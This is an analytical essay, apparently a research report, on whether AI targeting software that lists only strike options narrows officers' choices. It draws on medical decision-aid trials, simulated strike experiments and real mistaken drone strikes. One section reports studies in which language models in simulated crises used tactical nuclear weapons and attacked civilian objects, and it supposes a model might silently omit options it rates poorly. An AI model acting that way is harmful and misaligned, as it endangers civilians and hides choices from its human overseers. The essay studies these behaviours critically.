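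People who used an aid scored about 12 points higher out of 100 on tests of what they knew about their options than people given usual care. They were nearly twice as likely to have an accurate idea of the risks, and 1.75 times as likely to make an informed choice that fitted their values. Hypothetically, if 30% of patients made such a choice under usual care, about 53% would with an aid. The reviewers were less certain of the result on informed choices, which came from only 21 of the trials. Regret about the decision was about the same in both groups.

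The effect on what people chose is less clear. An earlier edition of *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions*, covering trials up to 2012, found that aids reduced the number of people choosing major elective surgery by 21% and the number choosing PSA screening by 13%. Later reviews of different sets of trials found smaller effects. *Patient decision support interventions for candidates considering elective surgeries* (Cheng, Bansback and colleagues, 2023) pooled 58 trials and found a 3% reduction in invasive treatment, which could easily be due to chance, although the effect varied with the type of surgery. *Decision Aids for Prostate Cancer Screening Choice*, a review of 19 trials with 12,781 men, found that aids possibly made no difference to whether men went ahead with screening.

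The rate of surgery can stay the same even when a decision aid changes many patients' choices. Suppose 50 patients in 100 have an operation under usual care. With an aid, ten of them might choose to wait, and ten of the other 50 might choose the operation. The rate would still be 50%, but a fifth of the patients would have chosen differently, perhaps more in line with what they wanted. The same could happen in a headquarters that added non-strike alternatives to its screens, so the number of strikes would be a poor measure of whether the change had worked.

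These trials give only indirect evidence about the effect of listing waiting as an option, because most of them test a whole aid. People who received an aid also received clearer risk figures, exercises to work out what mattered to them, or an extra conversation with a specialist. Some people in the comparison groups probably heard about waiting from their own doctors. To isolate the effect of listing waiting, researchers would have to give real patients two versions of the same aid, one with waiting listed and one without. An ethics committee would have good reason to object to leaving it out when waiting is a reasonable choice.

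Studies of decision aids that include active surveillance among the treatments have had mixed results. Collée and colleagues found 23 such studies, of which 21 were about prostate cancer and one, which wasn't randomised, was about thyroid cancer. In a trial of 743 men, 66% of those who used an online tool for working out their preferences chose active surveillance, compared with 54% of the others. But a trial of 72 men found no significant effect on treatment preferences, and in another, with 494 men, the aid led more men to choose brachytherapy (radiation from implanted seeds).

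Schofield, Quinn and colleagues (2025), in *An Online Treatment Decision Aid for Men with Low-risk Prostate Cancer*, found that an Australian aid called Navigate increased the uptake of active surveillance among eligible men. This is stronger evidence than any of the shopping experiments because the men were making real treatment decisions. However, the study tested the whole aid, so it doesn't isolate the effect of listing active surveillance as an option.

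### Asking what the options are

Patients can also ask what their options are. In *Three questions that patients can ask to improve the quality of information*, Shepherd and colleagues (2011) tested this by having two actors, playing women with depression, each visit the same 18 family doctors in Sydney. One actor asked which treatments were available, what good or harm each might do, and how likely those outcomes were. The other didn't ask these three questions. The doctors had agreed to such visits but didn't know when they would happen, and the actors recorded them secretly (Barratt, Shepherd and colleagues, 2010, *Three Simple Questions to Implement Evidence-Based Practice*).

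Doctors scored 21.4 out of 40 for the information they gave when they were asked the three questions, and the same doctors scored 16.6 when they were not. They also did more to involve the patient in the decision when asked. So people who know of more options than they mention will often supply the others if asked. This fits the Donovan demonstration, where a broader request produced options other than attacks.

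The scores combine information about all the treatments, so they don't show how often the questions brought up waiting. A later version of the third question added "What will happen if I do nothing?" Shepherd, Barratt and colleagues (2015), in *Can consumers learn to ask three questions to improve shared decision making?*, showed patients in a clinic's waiting room a four-minute video about the questions. Of the 63 patients who had a decision to make, 55 reported asking at least one of the questions. Across all 121 patients, 66 asked about their options and 49 asked the question that included doing nothing, the fewest for any of the three questions. A prompt can evidently get patients to ask questions, though perhaps least often about doing nothing.

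*Adaptation and qualitative evaluation of Ask 3 Questions* reports that most participants in a test of the German version valued the phrase "watch and wait" because doctors often don't discuss that option. A few thought doctors should raise it without being asked. It seems right that the officer, too, should be shown the option to wait without having to ask, since there may be no time to question anybody.

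Professionals will generally wait when someone tells them to. In the randomised trial *The effect of watchful waiting compared to immediate test ordering instructions*, researchers told some family doctors to hold off on blood tests for patients with unexplained complaints, and the doctors did so for 85% of those patients. Compared with doctors who tested immediately, they were also better at asking patients to return if the complaints lasted more than a month. But an instruction to wait leaves doctors little to decide, so the trial is weak evidence of how often they would have waited if waiting had only been an option on a list.

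### Calling it something other than cancer

Bell and colleagues ran two experiments on how the wording of a diagnosis affects the choice to wait. They asked 1,340 Australian men to imagine a diagnosis of low-risk prostate disease, and 1,435 women to imagine that their partner had received one. Participants could choose surgery, radiotherapy, active surveillance or PSA monitoring, a lighter regime of blood tests alone. The researchers varied whether the diagnosis was called a "cancer", a "neoplasm" (an abnormal growth) or a "lesion", and whether participants saw the chances of side effects and of the disease spreading under each option.

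With "cancer" and no figures, 16.5% of the men and 27.4% of the women preferred surgery or radiotherapy. With "neoplasm" and the figures, the shares fell to 7.3% and 14.8%. "Lesion" had little effect on the men and an inconsistent effect on the women. Among the men, neither the figures nor the word "neoplasm" had a clear effect alone. These results modestly support the Field Artillery Association's idea of replacing "target" with "entity" in the names of targeting phases, but they suggest that a new word works best alongside numbers for each option, and that some new words don't work.

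Half of the men chose PSA monitoring, which earlier studies of this kind hadn't offered. Bell and colleagues recommend that decision aids list more than one way of waiting. The popularity of this less intensive option is a good reason to do that, but every group in the experiment was offered it, so some or all of those men might have chosen active surveillance if it hadn't been listed. The choices were also hypothetical, and waiting may be harder for a man who has just had a positive biopsy than for one answering a survey.

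### From a tumour to a van

A patient who waits mostly risks his own life, whereas an officer puts other people at risk by either waiting or striking. The van may be carrying weapons to the next town, but a strike would kill the driver and perhaps bystanders. In Bell's experiments, 19% of the women wanted surgery or radiotherapy for their partner, compared with 13% of the men choosing for themselves. This hints that people may be readier to act when deciding for someone else. If officers share that tendency, they may be readier to act than patients are. But the women were trying to protect the person who would undergo the treatment, while an officer considering a strike is not trying to protect the driver.

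The analogy fails most clearly on consent. Doctors regard a decision as good partly because it fits the patient's values, and the patient can refuse any treatment. The driver has no say, and an officer's choice doesn't become good by fitting the officer's own values. A military test could be whether the choice fitted the commander's guidance, but that would leave out the driver's and the villagers' interests unless the guidance included them. So the best-supported benefits of decision aids that might carry over are better knowledge of the options and their risks.

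Tumours can be hard to assess, and doctors in ProtecT often misjudged them. By the measures of the time, more than three quarters of the men had low-risk disease, but newer methods put up to a third of them at intermediate or high risk. However, monitoring a tumour doesn't change how it behaves, and the patient usually comes back for the next test. The van's driver may hear the drone, turn off under some trees and change vehicles. Officers who wait are therefore much more likely than doctors to lose the chance to act, and this is probably the strongest reason from the medical comparison to doubt that waiting works as well for officers as for patients.

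The difference in time is even larger, since a man with low-risk prostate cancer can think for weeks and an officer might have 72 seconds for the whole decision. Stacey and colleagues found that using an aid during a consultation lengthened it by 1.5 minutes on average, which a doctor can usually spare but the officer can't. Aids that patients used beforehand didn't lengthen the consultation. A headquarters could likewise compare striking, stopping and following vehicles of this kind before any particular van appears, so that the officer only has to check which answer applies.

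Medicine's largest advantage is that researchers recorded what happened to the people who waited. The ProtecT trial had complete follow-up for 98% of the men, and an independent committee judged the causes of death without favouring any treatment. Because the trial assigned treatments at random, the men who waited resembled the men who had surgery, and the difference in their outcomes was a fair measure of any harm waiting caused. No military could choose at random which vans to strike and which to stop at a checkpoint in a real war, but researchers can do something similar in hypothetical scenarios.

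## Experiments with simulated strike decisions

In simulated strike decisions, soldiers and cadets often disregard what a machine tells them, which is evidence against the simple claim that people approve whatever the software nominates. In most of these experiments, though, people could choose only between attacking and not attacking, so the results are not evidence about whether they would wait or try to capture the target.

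### A replica of the targeting screen

The study closest to the officer's job is *Black Box Warfare* (2026), which the Journal of Conflict Resolution published online in July. Shereshevsky carried it out with Ryan Shandler, a cybersecurity researcher, and Michael Gross, a political scientist. They reconstructed a decision support system that a military uses for targeting and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Some participants got information about a target from the software and others from human intelligence officers.

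Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from people than when it came from software. The difference was largest when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. One question in the project's description, University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, was whether personnel would defer to the software because it seemed objective and efficient. Participants instead showed what researchers call algorithm aversion, which means discounting a machine's advice even when it may be as good as a person's or better.

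Someone who rubber-stamps nominations would approve them regardless of their source, so this result counts against the rubber-stamp claim. But it measures the difference between two groups, not how careful either group was. If, hypothetically, 90% approved the human nominations and 80% approved the machine's, the participants would show algorithm aversion while still approving most of what they saw.

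More detailed information about the target eliminated the gap. According to the abstract, this "explainable AI" led to more thoughtful evaluations of the software's recommendations. That may well be an improvement, but it also means that an army could get more approvals by adding details to the screen, even for bad nominations if the details looked convincing.

Both the abstract and Shereshevsky's account are about approving strikes. Neither mentions an option to request another hour of surveillance or send soldiers instead. Results that record only approval or refusal would not distinguish a participant who turned down a strike because a checkpoint seemed better from one who distrusted the software.

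### Friend or foe in ten seconds

Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. An adviser, described as either an AI or a human analyst, then gave an opinion that was right or wrong at random, and participants could keep or change their answer. The experiment covers only the identification that comes before a strike decision, because nobody was asked whether to shoot.

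In the easier trials, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9% of the time, and the public 9.0%. These percentages seem to include trials in which the AI was right. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated rates of 8.3% and 18.2% for trials with wrong advice only. The cadets were also better at the task in practice, getting 77% of the aircraft right, while the public got 52%, which is close to chance. The researchers adjusted for this in the model and still found a difference.

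Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%, and they conclude that distrust was much more common than excessive trust. Those two figures are hard to interpret. They describe the analysis as covering advice that contradicted the participant's first answer, but the 516 cadet trials in it nearly match the number of easier trials in which cadets got any AI advice (236 cadets × 5 trials × 4/9 ≈ 524). If the analysis included all of those trials, a cadet who answered correctly, received matching advice and kept the answer would count as rejecting correct advice.

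The finding about wrong advice doesn't have this problem. Cadets were nearly twice as likely to change their answer when the adviser had supposedly been tested extensively, but whether the adviser was an AI or a person made little difference. This is fairly reassuring about trained people, because it is roughly how an officer should treat a nomination.

People who distrust a machine may still decide to fire. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

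The experiment also couldn't test errors of omission, the kind most relevant to the concern about strike-only lists, because participants could revise an answer only after receiving advice.

### Shoot, or let the clip run

*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes an Australian experiment in which 81 trainee officers had to decide whether to shoot. They watched video clips of about 20 seconds each and played a gunner protecting colleagues at a checkpoint from 500 metres away. In each clip, somebody appeared and eventually produced either a weapon or a harmless object, such as a camera. Some clips had labels like those that computer-vision software adds, and some of the labels were wrong.

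Trainees could click to shoot or let the clip finish, so they could wait a few seconds to see what the person was holding. This is one of the few experiments that allowed any observation. Trainees couldn't shout a warning, tell their colleagues to take cover or have the person searched.

In a first round with 54 trainees, the labels had no statistically significant effect on whether trainees made the right decision. The researchers suspected that the clips were too clear for anyone to need labels, so they blurred the clips for a second round with 27 other trainees. The labels again had no significant effect, although a moderate effect could easily go undetected in a group that small. Many trainees reported that they stopped trusting the labels after noticing the first mistake.

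Trainees do not seem to have hesitated to pull the trigger, although Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues also infer that they did. According to their model, when a person in military clothing carried a rifle and the label was wrong, trainees made the right decision 94% of the time in the clearer clips. When the same person carried a camera, they were right only 32% of the time, which means they shot about two thirds of the time.

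The inference about hesitation comes from two other percentages, 96.1% accuracy for withholding fire and 68.9% for shooting. If half the clips called for each response, as the design implies, the two should average to the overall accuracy, but they average 82.5% and overall accuracy was 77.6%. The numbers fit if 68.9% is the share of shots that were justified. In that case, trainees fired in about 68% of the clearer clips, when only half called for it. Most of the mistakes came from the clips with the unusually shaped camera, so the trainees probably misidentified it and weren't simply eager to shoot. An officer could also misidentify whatever is under the van's tarpaulin, and a closer look would help more than a better choice of weapon.

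### A robot that disagreed at random

An older experiment found much more deference. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), 135 people played a drone operator. In each of 12 trials, they saw eight grey images for 0.65 seconds each, marked with enemy or ally symbols. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to identify it as enemy or ally from memory. A humanoid robot, either in the room or projected on a screen, agreed or disagreed at random. Participants could then change their identification before choosing whether to fire a missile or withdraw.

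When the robot disagreed, people reversed their identification 58.3% of the time and their decision about killing 61.9% of the time. Their accuracy in those trials fell from about 72% to 54%. In a second experiment, which varied how human the robot looked, people again deferred to it in most cases.

This experiment tested memory under conditions that made people unsure of themselves. Participants who gave in to the robot had rated their initial confidence at about 49 out of 100, compared with 66 for those who did not. They never learned whether they or the robot had been right, so unlike the Australian trainees, who caught mistakes in the labels, they could not catch the robot's mistakes. Holbrook and colleagues state that they didn't intend the task to model real target identification.

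The experiments probably conflict less than they seem to. People rely on a machine when they can't see the answer for themselves, and otherwise trust their own eyes. An officer watching a van may see without help that it is a van, but has little besides the software's classification to indicate that it carries weapons. Deference is a real danger on that question, even for an officer who would readily overrule the software about the van's colour.

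People also deferred to the robot in both directions. Those who had first identified an enemy were more likely to change their minds than those who had first identified an ally, so the robot was more likely to dissuade people from a strike than to persuade them to make one. But the only alternative to a strike it suggested was withdrawing. It never suggested delaying the decision, for example by circling for ten minutes to take another look.

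### The second person in the farmhouse

Uncertainty about a person can make a strike seem more acceptable, even when no machine is giving advice. *What I don't know can hurt you* (Danielson, Conway and Vonasch, 2024) described an American pilot who has found an Islamic State operative, known for making chemical weapons, in a farmhouse with someone else. In the first study, 464 Americans decided whether the pilot should fire, killing both people, or refuse, letting both live.

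When the second person was an innocent civilian, 24.2% of participants wanted the pilot to fire, compared with 77.9% when the person was another Islamic State soldier. When the description gave no information about the person, 58.5% wanted the pilot to fire, so participants treated an unidentified person more like an enemy than like a civilian. In a follow-up with 93 people, 61% assumed that the unidentified person belonged to Islamic State.

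In a later study, only about half of the participants made that assumption, whether the war was real or fictional. Assumptions about guilt don't fully explain the choice to fire, since 40% of participants still wanted to fire when told that the chance of guilt was exactly even. In an earlier study, many who favoured firing had argued that one death was better than the hundreds that chemical weapons might cause.

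Participants could fire or refuse, but they couldn't keep watching the farmhouse to see whether the stranger left or did something that showed who they were. Refusing meant letting a maker of chemical weapons go. Some of the 58.5% who chose to fire may have wanted to kill both people, while others may have only thought it better than doing nothing. Those who fired were less comfortable with their decision than those who refused, averaging 4.6 out of 7 against 5.4. This could be because some of them wanted another option, but killing a stranger is uncomfortable even for someone who thinks it is right.

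### What a yes-or-no answer hides

Suppose that 100 officers each see the van and can only strike or refuse, and that 60 strike. Researchers then add the checkpoint to the screen, and 30 officers choose it. With these invented numbers, the 30 could come from either group:

| | Strike | Refuse | Checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original screen | 60 | 40 | – |
| Checkpoint added, and it attracts officers who would have struck | 30 | 40 | 30 |
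| Checkpoint added, and it attracts officers who would have refused | 60 | 10 | 30 |

In the second row, the strike-only screen had caused 30 strikes that officers didn't prefer. In the third row, it had caused none, but it had led officers to let 30 vans drive on when they would rather have stopped them. An experiment that offers only the original screen would produce the first-row result in both cases. Testing 2,015 people instead of 100 would make the 60% more precise but wouldn't help tell the two cases apart.

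The same problem affects the finding about explanations. If a more detailed screen raised approvals from 60 to 70, the extra ten officers might have overcome an unreasonable distrust of the software, or they might equally have been officers who would have used the checkpoint. A researcher who counts only approvals can't distinguish these cases.

None of these experiments gave one group a strike-only list and another group the same list with waiting or capture added. Premise B, the claim that people seldom add missing options, and the first half of Premise C therefore have no direct test in a strike decision. Evidence against automation bias doesn't provide one, because in Talbert's triage trap the officer may judge every nomination on the screen well.

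Refusals affect how much harm a strike-only list can cause. An officer who rejects all nine strikes hasn't stopped the van, but hasn't killed anyone and has a moment to think of something else. If officers refuse often, the harm from a narrow list may come more from missed captures and missed intelligence than from needless deaths.

### Language models with concessions on the menu

Researchers have also had language models make the decisions in simulated conflicts, sometimes with restraint as an explicit option. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Claude and other models chose actions from a ladder in simulated nuclear crises. The ladder ran from Complete Surrender, at −95, through Return to Start Line, at 0, to Strategic Nuclear War, at 1,000. It had eight options below zero, the mildest being Minimal Concession.

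No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved making a concession. The most accommodating option any model chose was Return to Start Line, which models picked 45 times (6.9% of choices, which implies about 650 in all). When models de-escalated, they became less aggressive without conceding anything, even when they were losing. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games but never started an all-out nuclear war. In open-ended scenarios, one model used tactical nuclear weapons only 17% of the time, so behaviour varied a good deal with the model and the situation.

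These models had eight ways to back down and used none of them, so a longer list of options does not necessarily produce restraint by itself. By contrast, the language model that planned StarCraft battles for the US Army Research Laboratory had no command for holding its position.

However, all eight were concessions or forms of surrender, and a player trying to win has reason to avoid an option called "surrender". Waiting for the van to reach a checkpoint, by contrast, concedes nothing to the armed group. The names on the nuclear ladder may have discouraged the models from choosing these options, much as the suggested weekend in Des Moines discouraged shoppers from saving. Every game also seems to have used the same ladder, so we can't tell from the results whether the models would have escalated further without the lower rungs.

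*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested models on decisions closer to targeting. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1 chose actions for countries over several turns in 90 simulated crises across three regions. All three attacked civilian objects, which the law of war forbids. LLaMA did so an average of 3.47 times per simulation and Gemini 0.90 times. The models also accepted more harm as a crisis went on. Drinkall's score for expected civilian casualties per strike rose from an average of 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

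These models are old by late-2026 standards, so the rates are a poor guide to what a current system would do. The difference between models is more likely to remain a practical concern, because a headquarters that switched models might change how much civilian harm it accepted in its plans without anyone deciding to.

Drinkall's four main measures cover attacks on civilian objects, attacks on objects with both civilian and military uses, and average and maximum expected casualties. A model could score well on all four while striking every time, provided it chose careful strikes, just as the officer could by picking the safest of the nine. Measuring restraint would require counting how often a model held fire when it had a lawful target.

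In both studies the models chose actions themselves, whereas a decision support system drafts options for a person. A model that would never choose a concession might still list one if an officer asked for a full range of responses. It might also leave out options it rates poorly, in which case its preferences would limit the officer's choices without the officer knowing.

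## Strikes that longer observation might have averted

The best evidence on the second half of Premise C, that a non-strike alternative would have turned out better, comes from real strikes after which investigators learned who was in the vehicle. Simulated strikes can't provide that evidence. In two well-documented mistaken American strikes, in Kabul in 2021 and Uruzgan in 2010, crews had already watched the vehicles for hours. Watching longer might have prevented both strikes, but only if somebody had used the time to question what they thought they were seeing.

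### Eight hours behind a white Corolla

On 29 August 2021, US forces were evacuating people from Kabul airport. Three days earlier, a bomber from ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of Islamic State, had killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at an airport gate. General Kenneth McKenzie, who led US Central Command (CENTCOM), later gave an hour-by-hour account at a press briefing, transcribed in CENTCOM's *General Kenneth F. McKenzie Jr. Commander of U.S. Central Command* (2021). He said his command had received more than 60 pieces of intelligence about imminent threats in 36 hours. Many mentioned a white Toyota Corolla, the most common kind of car in Afghanistan.

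That morning as many as six Reaper drones were watching a compound that the military linked to ISIS-K. At 8:52 a white Corolla pulled up, driven by Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid organisation. The table combines McKenzie's timeline with details from Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike*.

| Time | What the drones showed | What the strike cell thought | What it was |
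|---|---|---|---|
| 8:52 | A man at the compound hands over a bag | A meeting with ISIS-K, and a bag like the one in the airport attack | Ahmadi's boss handing over a laptop bag |
| 9:35 | Three men enter a second compound | Another suspicious stop | The aid organisation's office |
| 2:00 to 3:47 | Men load the boot | Explosives | Containers of water for Ahmadi's home |
| 4:51 | The car backs into a courtyard and a man walks up | A co-conspirator | Ahmadi's cousin, a former US military contractor |

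At 4:53 a Hellfire missile hit the car and killed three men and seven children.

Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, interviewed 29 people for the official inquiry, including 22 who had been directly involved. The public summary, the Department of Defense's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021), attributes the civilian casualties to execution errors, communication breakdowns and confirmation bias, the habit of reading new evidence as support for what one already believes. Said found no violation of the law of war.

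A hypothetical example shows how eight hours of watching can make a cell's judgment worse. Suppose the cell starts out thinking the driver is equally likely to be a bomber or harmless. It then makes five observations, such as seeing a bag or some jugs, and treats each as twice as likely if he is a bomber. The odds double five times, to 32 to 1, so the cell is now 97% sure. But if an aid worker is just as likely as a bomber to carry bags and jugs, the observations are not evidence either way, and the chance is still 50%. A sixth observation of the same kind would have made the cell more certain without changing that chance. The experiments on unpacking suggest that having someone name the innocent explanations at each stop might have slowed the cell's growing certainty. Said did propose red-teaming, in which someone is assigned to argue against the group's conclusion.

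Accounts conflict on whether the first compound was an ISIS-K site. McKenzie said it definitely was, and that militants fired rockets from there the next day. Just Security cites later New York Times reporting that the military still didn't know where the real site was. The Intercept's *No Accountability in Military Probe of Kabul Drone Strike* (2021) reports that Said told reporters US forces never found the Corolla they should have been following.

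### The last two minutes

To protect bystanders, the strike cell waited until the car was stationary and used a single missile with a fuse set to go off inside the vehicle. An officer comparing nine strike options could hardly have found a more careful one. Micah Zenko, a political scientist who studies drone strikes, told The Intercept that mistakes like this are "never a weaponeering problem" and almost always come from the intelligence.

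Said's team found that the video showed a child in the courtyard two minutes before launch, but nobody in the cell had noticed at the time, according to CBS News' *Pentagon probe found no negligence in botched Kabul airstrike*. Nine seconds before launch, four adults and two children were visible. Said thought they were easy to miss unless someone was specifically looking for them. CIA analysts reportedly had signs that children were present, but they were working elsewhere and the warning didn't reach the operators in time. One participant, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *New documents show US knew botched Afghan strike killed civilians within hours*, learned about the civilians in the courtyard some 25 minutes after the strike.

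The cell had at least three other options at 4:51:

- It could have kept watching with a missile ready. The car was three kilometres from the airport, and McKenzie feared that it could reach the boundary in moments. A later strike might also have had to hit a moving car in a busy street.
- It could have relied on the airport's defences. Commanders had already closed the gates for a time because of the threats, at the price of taking in fewer evacuees.
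- It could have tried to get the car stopped. There were no American patrols in the city by then, so this would probably have meant asking the Taliban, who ran checkpoints there. Few American officers would have liked that idea.

In hindsight, all three alternatives were better than the Kabul strike, because the car threatened nobody. A few more minutes of watching might well have saved the children, if someone had been looking for them. So the second half of Premise C holds for this strike.

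The first half, that the officers would have chosen one of these options if they had seen it listed, is much more doubtful. They had already been observing since that morning. They stopped because they believed a bomb was about to reach the airport, and listing "observe longer" as an option probably wouldn't have changed that belief. A prompt to look for children, or to think of an innocent explanation for the jugs, seems more likely to have helped.

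McKenzie insisted that this "was not a rushed strike", but said in the same briefing that there had been no time to establish the driver's pattern of life, meaning his normal routine. I would not exactly call that a contradiction, because even following a car for as long as eight hours gives little time to learn who somebody is.

Patience worked in a strike in eastern Afghanistan two days earlier. The crew had found an ISIS-K planner at a compound with his family. According to the blog Geographical Imaginations (2023), they reportedly waited until his wife and children had left, then fired a missile that carries blades instead of explosives. They were waiting for a safer moment, not for information about the target, so they knew what to look for.

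### Three vehicles in Uruzgan

Before dawn on 21 February 2010, a Predator drone crew in Nevada began following three vehicles in the Afghan province of Uruzgan. The commander of an American special forces team on the ground some kilometres away came to believe that the vehicles were carrying Taliban fighters who meant to outflank the team. US helicopters attacked after the drone crew had tracked the vehicles for more than three hours. The passengers were civilians, and the strike killed as many as 23 of them.

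Major General Timothy McHale, who investigated the attack, found that the drone crew had ignored or played down signs that this was not an attacking force. Analysts in Florida who were watching the same video had reported children. As the crew and the ground team talked, the children came to be described as adolescents, and then as people old enough to fight. By the time of the attack, the vehicles were driving away from the soldiers they were supposedly about to surround.

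The case for waiting is stronger here than in Kabul. The convoy was heading away from the troops, so they had more time with every minute, and the helicopters could perhaps have fired warning shots or flown low enough to see who got out. As in Kabul, though, the crews had time and used it to confirm what they expected.

The public record of the investigation does not identify a machine-made list as a cause in either case. People picked out the vehicles, interpreted the video, and stopped asking whether to strike. Narrowing happened without strike-only software, which is a problem for the view that such software creates it. The cases fit Talbert's version better, in which the software speeds up something that armies already do. Removing the software, or adding a button to it, would therefore leave much of the problem in place.

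### Tactical patience

Tactical patience means holding fire, when the situation allows, to learn more or wait for a safer moment. The US military's interest in it grew out of the war in Afghanistan. In May 2009 an American air strike on the village of Granai killed dozens of civilians. That July General Stanley McChrystal, the new commander of NATO forces there, issued a directive telling leaders to scrutinise and limit air strikes on homes. Troops could still call for one in self-defence if no other option would deal with the threat. The directive thus made people consider alternatives before striking a house, roughly the step that a strike-only screen leaves out.

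The United Nations counted 552 civilian deaths from air strikes in 2008 and 359 in 2009, although the directive was in force for only half of 2009. The Uruzgan strike still happened seven months after the directive was issued.

In 2010 Sarah Sewall of Harvard and Larry Lewis of CNA, a research organisation that works mainly for the US Navy, led a military study of civilian casualties. Lewis published further lessons in 2013. Misidentification was a leading cause of the deaths. Troops saw people digging, carrying something or driving towards them, and took them for fighters. Lewis recommended tactical patience and what he called tactical alternatives, and the US Army's 2012 manual on civilian casualties also adopted the idea of patience. Lewis saw no sign that the efforts to protect civilians had made the force less effective or led to more deaths among its troops.

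That last finding is hard to check from total deaths. American deaths in Afghanistan roughly doubled in 2009 and rose again in 2010, but the number of troops was also growing fast, and they were moving into the most violent provinces. Comparing districts is more informative. Luke Condra and colleagues found in 2010 that after an average incident in which NATO forces harmed civilians (about two casualties), a district had around six more violent incidents over the next six weeks. So restraint may make troops safer later, even where it puts them in more danger at first.

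This is little comfort to troops in danger now. In September 2009, in the village of Ganjgal, insurgents ambushed a group of Afghan soldiers and their American advisers, who called repeatedly for artillery and air support and got very little. Five Americans died, one of them weeks later. Many people blamed McChrystal's directive, but it allowed support in such a case. Military investigators mostly blamed officers at a nearby headquarters, whom they found inattentive and ineffective. Still, a rule can do harm when nervous staff apply it too strictly. General David Petraeus seems to have thought so, because when he took over in 2010 he forbade subordinate commanders from tightening the rules further without his approval.

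### When waiting is worth the risk

The van example can illustrate when waiting is better than striking immediately. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the van has a 0.8 probability of being a valid target. Destroying a valid target gains 10 points, and destroying a harmless one loses 30. The officer can strike now or wait until the drone has identified the van, but waiting gives a valid target a 0.3 chance of escaping.

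- Striking now is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 points.
- Waiting is worth 0.8 × 0.7 × 10 = 5.6 points, because the officer never hits a harmless van but loses some of the valid ones.

If the officer is 95% sure, striking becomes the better choice. It is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 30 = 8, while waiting is worth 0.95 × 0.7 × 10 = 6.65. The two options are worth the same when the officer is about 91% sure. An officer who is 80% sure may feel nearly as confident as one who is 95% sure, but should wait rather than strike.

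This model leaves out several things, and some of them matter more than the numbers in it. It treats an escape as worth nothing, but an escaped van may deliver weapons that kill people. At 80% confidence, if each escape costs more than 15 points, striking now is again the better choice. The commanders in Kabul had just lost 13 people to a bomber, so they would have put that cost very high. (Closing the gates lowered it, which is one way that a non-strike measure can buy time for another.)

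The model also assumes that waiting will show whether the driver is a threat. Suppose the officer waits, learns nothing and strikes anyway, and a harmless driver stays in view because he has no reason to flee. Waiting is then worth 5.6 − 6 = −0.4 points, which is worse than striking at once. The effect of waiting was worse still in Kabul, because the cell grew more confident as it watched. By the end the officers probably put the chance of a threat well above 91%. That estimate was wrong, and with it even a correct calculation would have favored striking.

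Drones are also scarce. McKenzie said limited resources kept his people from following anyone else as closely as Ahmadi, so the real threat, whatever it was, got less attention. The model includes only two options. A third, sending soldiers to stop the van, would need its own estimates of the chance of success and the danger to the soldiers. The law may make these calculations unnecessary, because in some cases it requires an attacker to verify a doubtful target.

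### A school inside an old perimeter

A building can't move, so in the model its chance of escape is close to zero. Waiting is then better than striking at any confidence below certainty, unless delay has some other drawback, such as losing surprise. The strike on the school in Minab, on the first day of the war with Iran, therefore seems the easiest of these cases to have prevented.

On 28 February 2026 a Tomahawk cruise missile hit Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school. Livingstone (2026) reports in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* that UN and Iranian officials put the dead at 168 or more, including over 100 children under 12. The school was less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. Satellite images analysed by Amnesty International indicate that the building was inside the base's perimeter until a wall appeared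 between 2013 and 2016.

The leading explanation is therefore old target data. A record made before the wall went up may have correctly listed the building as part of the base. If nobody updated it, it was about ten years out of date when the missile was launched. Another hour of watching the building might have helped, but so might checking a recent photograph in any of those years.

AI got much of the early blame, as the title of Baker's article on the strike indicates, but it isn't clear whether Maven or any other software nominated the building or raised its priority. It is also unclear who last checked the record, or whether the pace of the first day left less time for checking. Software that draws on an old database can repeat a human mistake quickly, but planners with paper files could have made this one too. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September said that human approval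 may not be enough to guarantee control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). If the old record misled people in Minab, the warning applies with or without AI, because someone who approves a strike from a wrong record has little reason to stop. A "hold" option would have helped only if it led that person to ask how old the information was.

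### Somalia before and after Maven

Single cases can't show whether targeting software changes how often such mistakes happen. Namir Shabibi, working with the monitoring group Airwars, tried to find out by comparing strikes in Somalia before and after Maven's first computer-vision tools arrived. According to Shabibi's *Maven's dawn* (2026), US special forces there got the tools in December 2017. The figures below come from Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026), a summary of the version that The Intercept published in November 2026.

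| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from the higher number of strikes. At the earlier average toll per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. So roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths correspond to the higher number of strikes, and 19 to a higher toll per strike. The increase from additional strikes fits Shereshevsky's argument that finding more targets with software leads to more destruction even if nobody becomes more careless.

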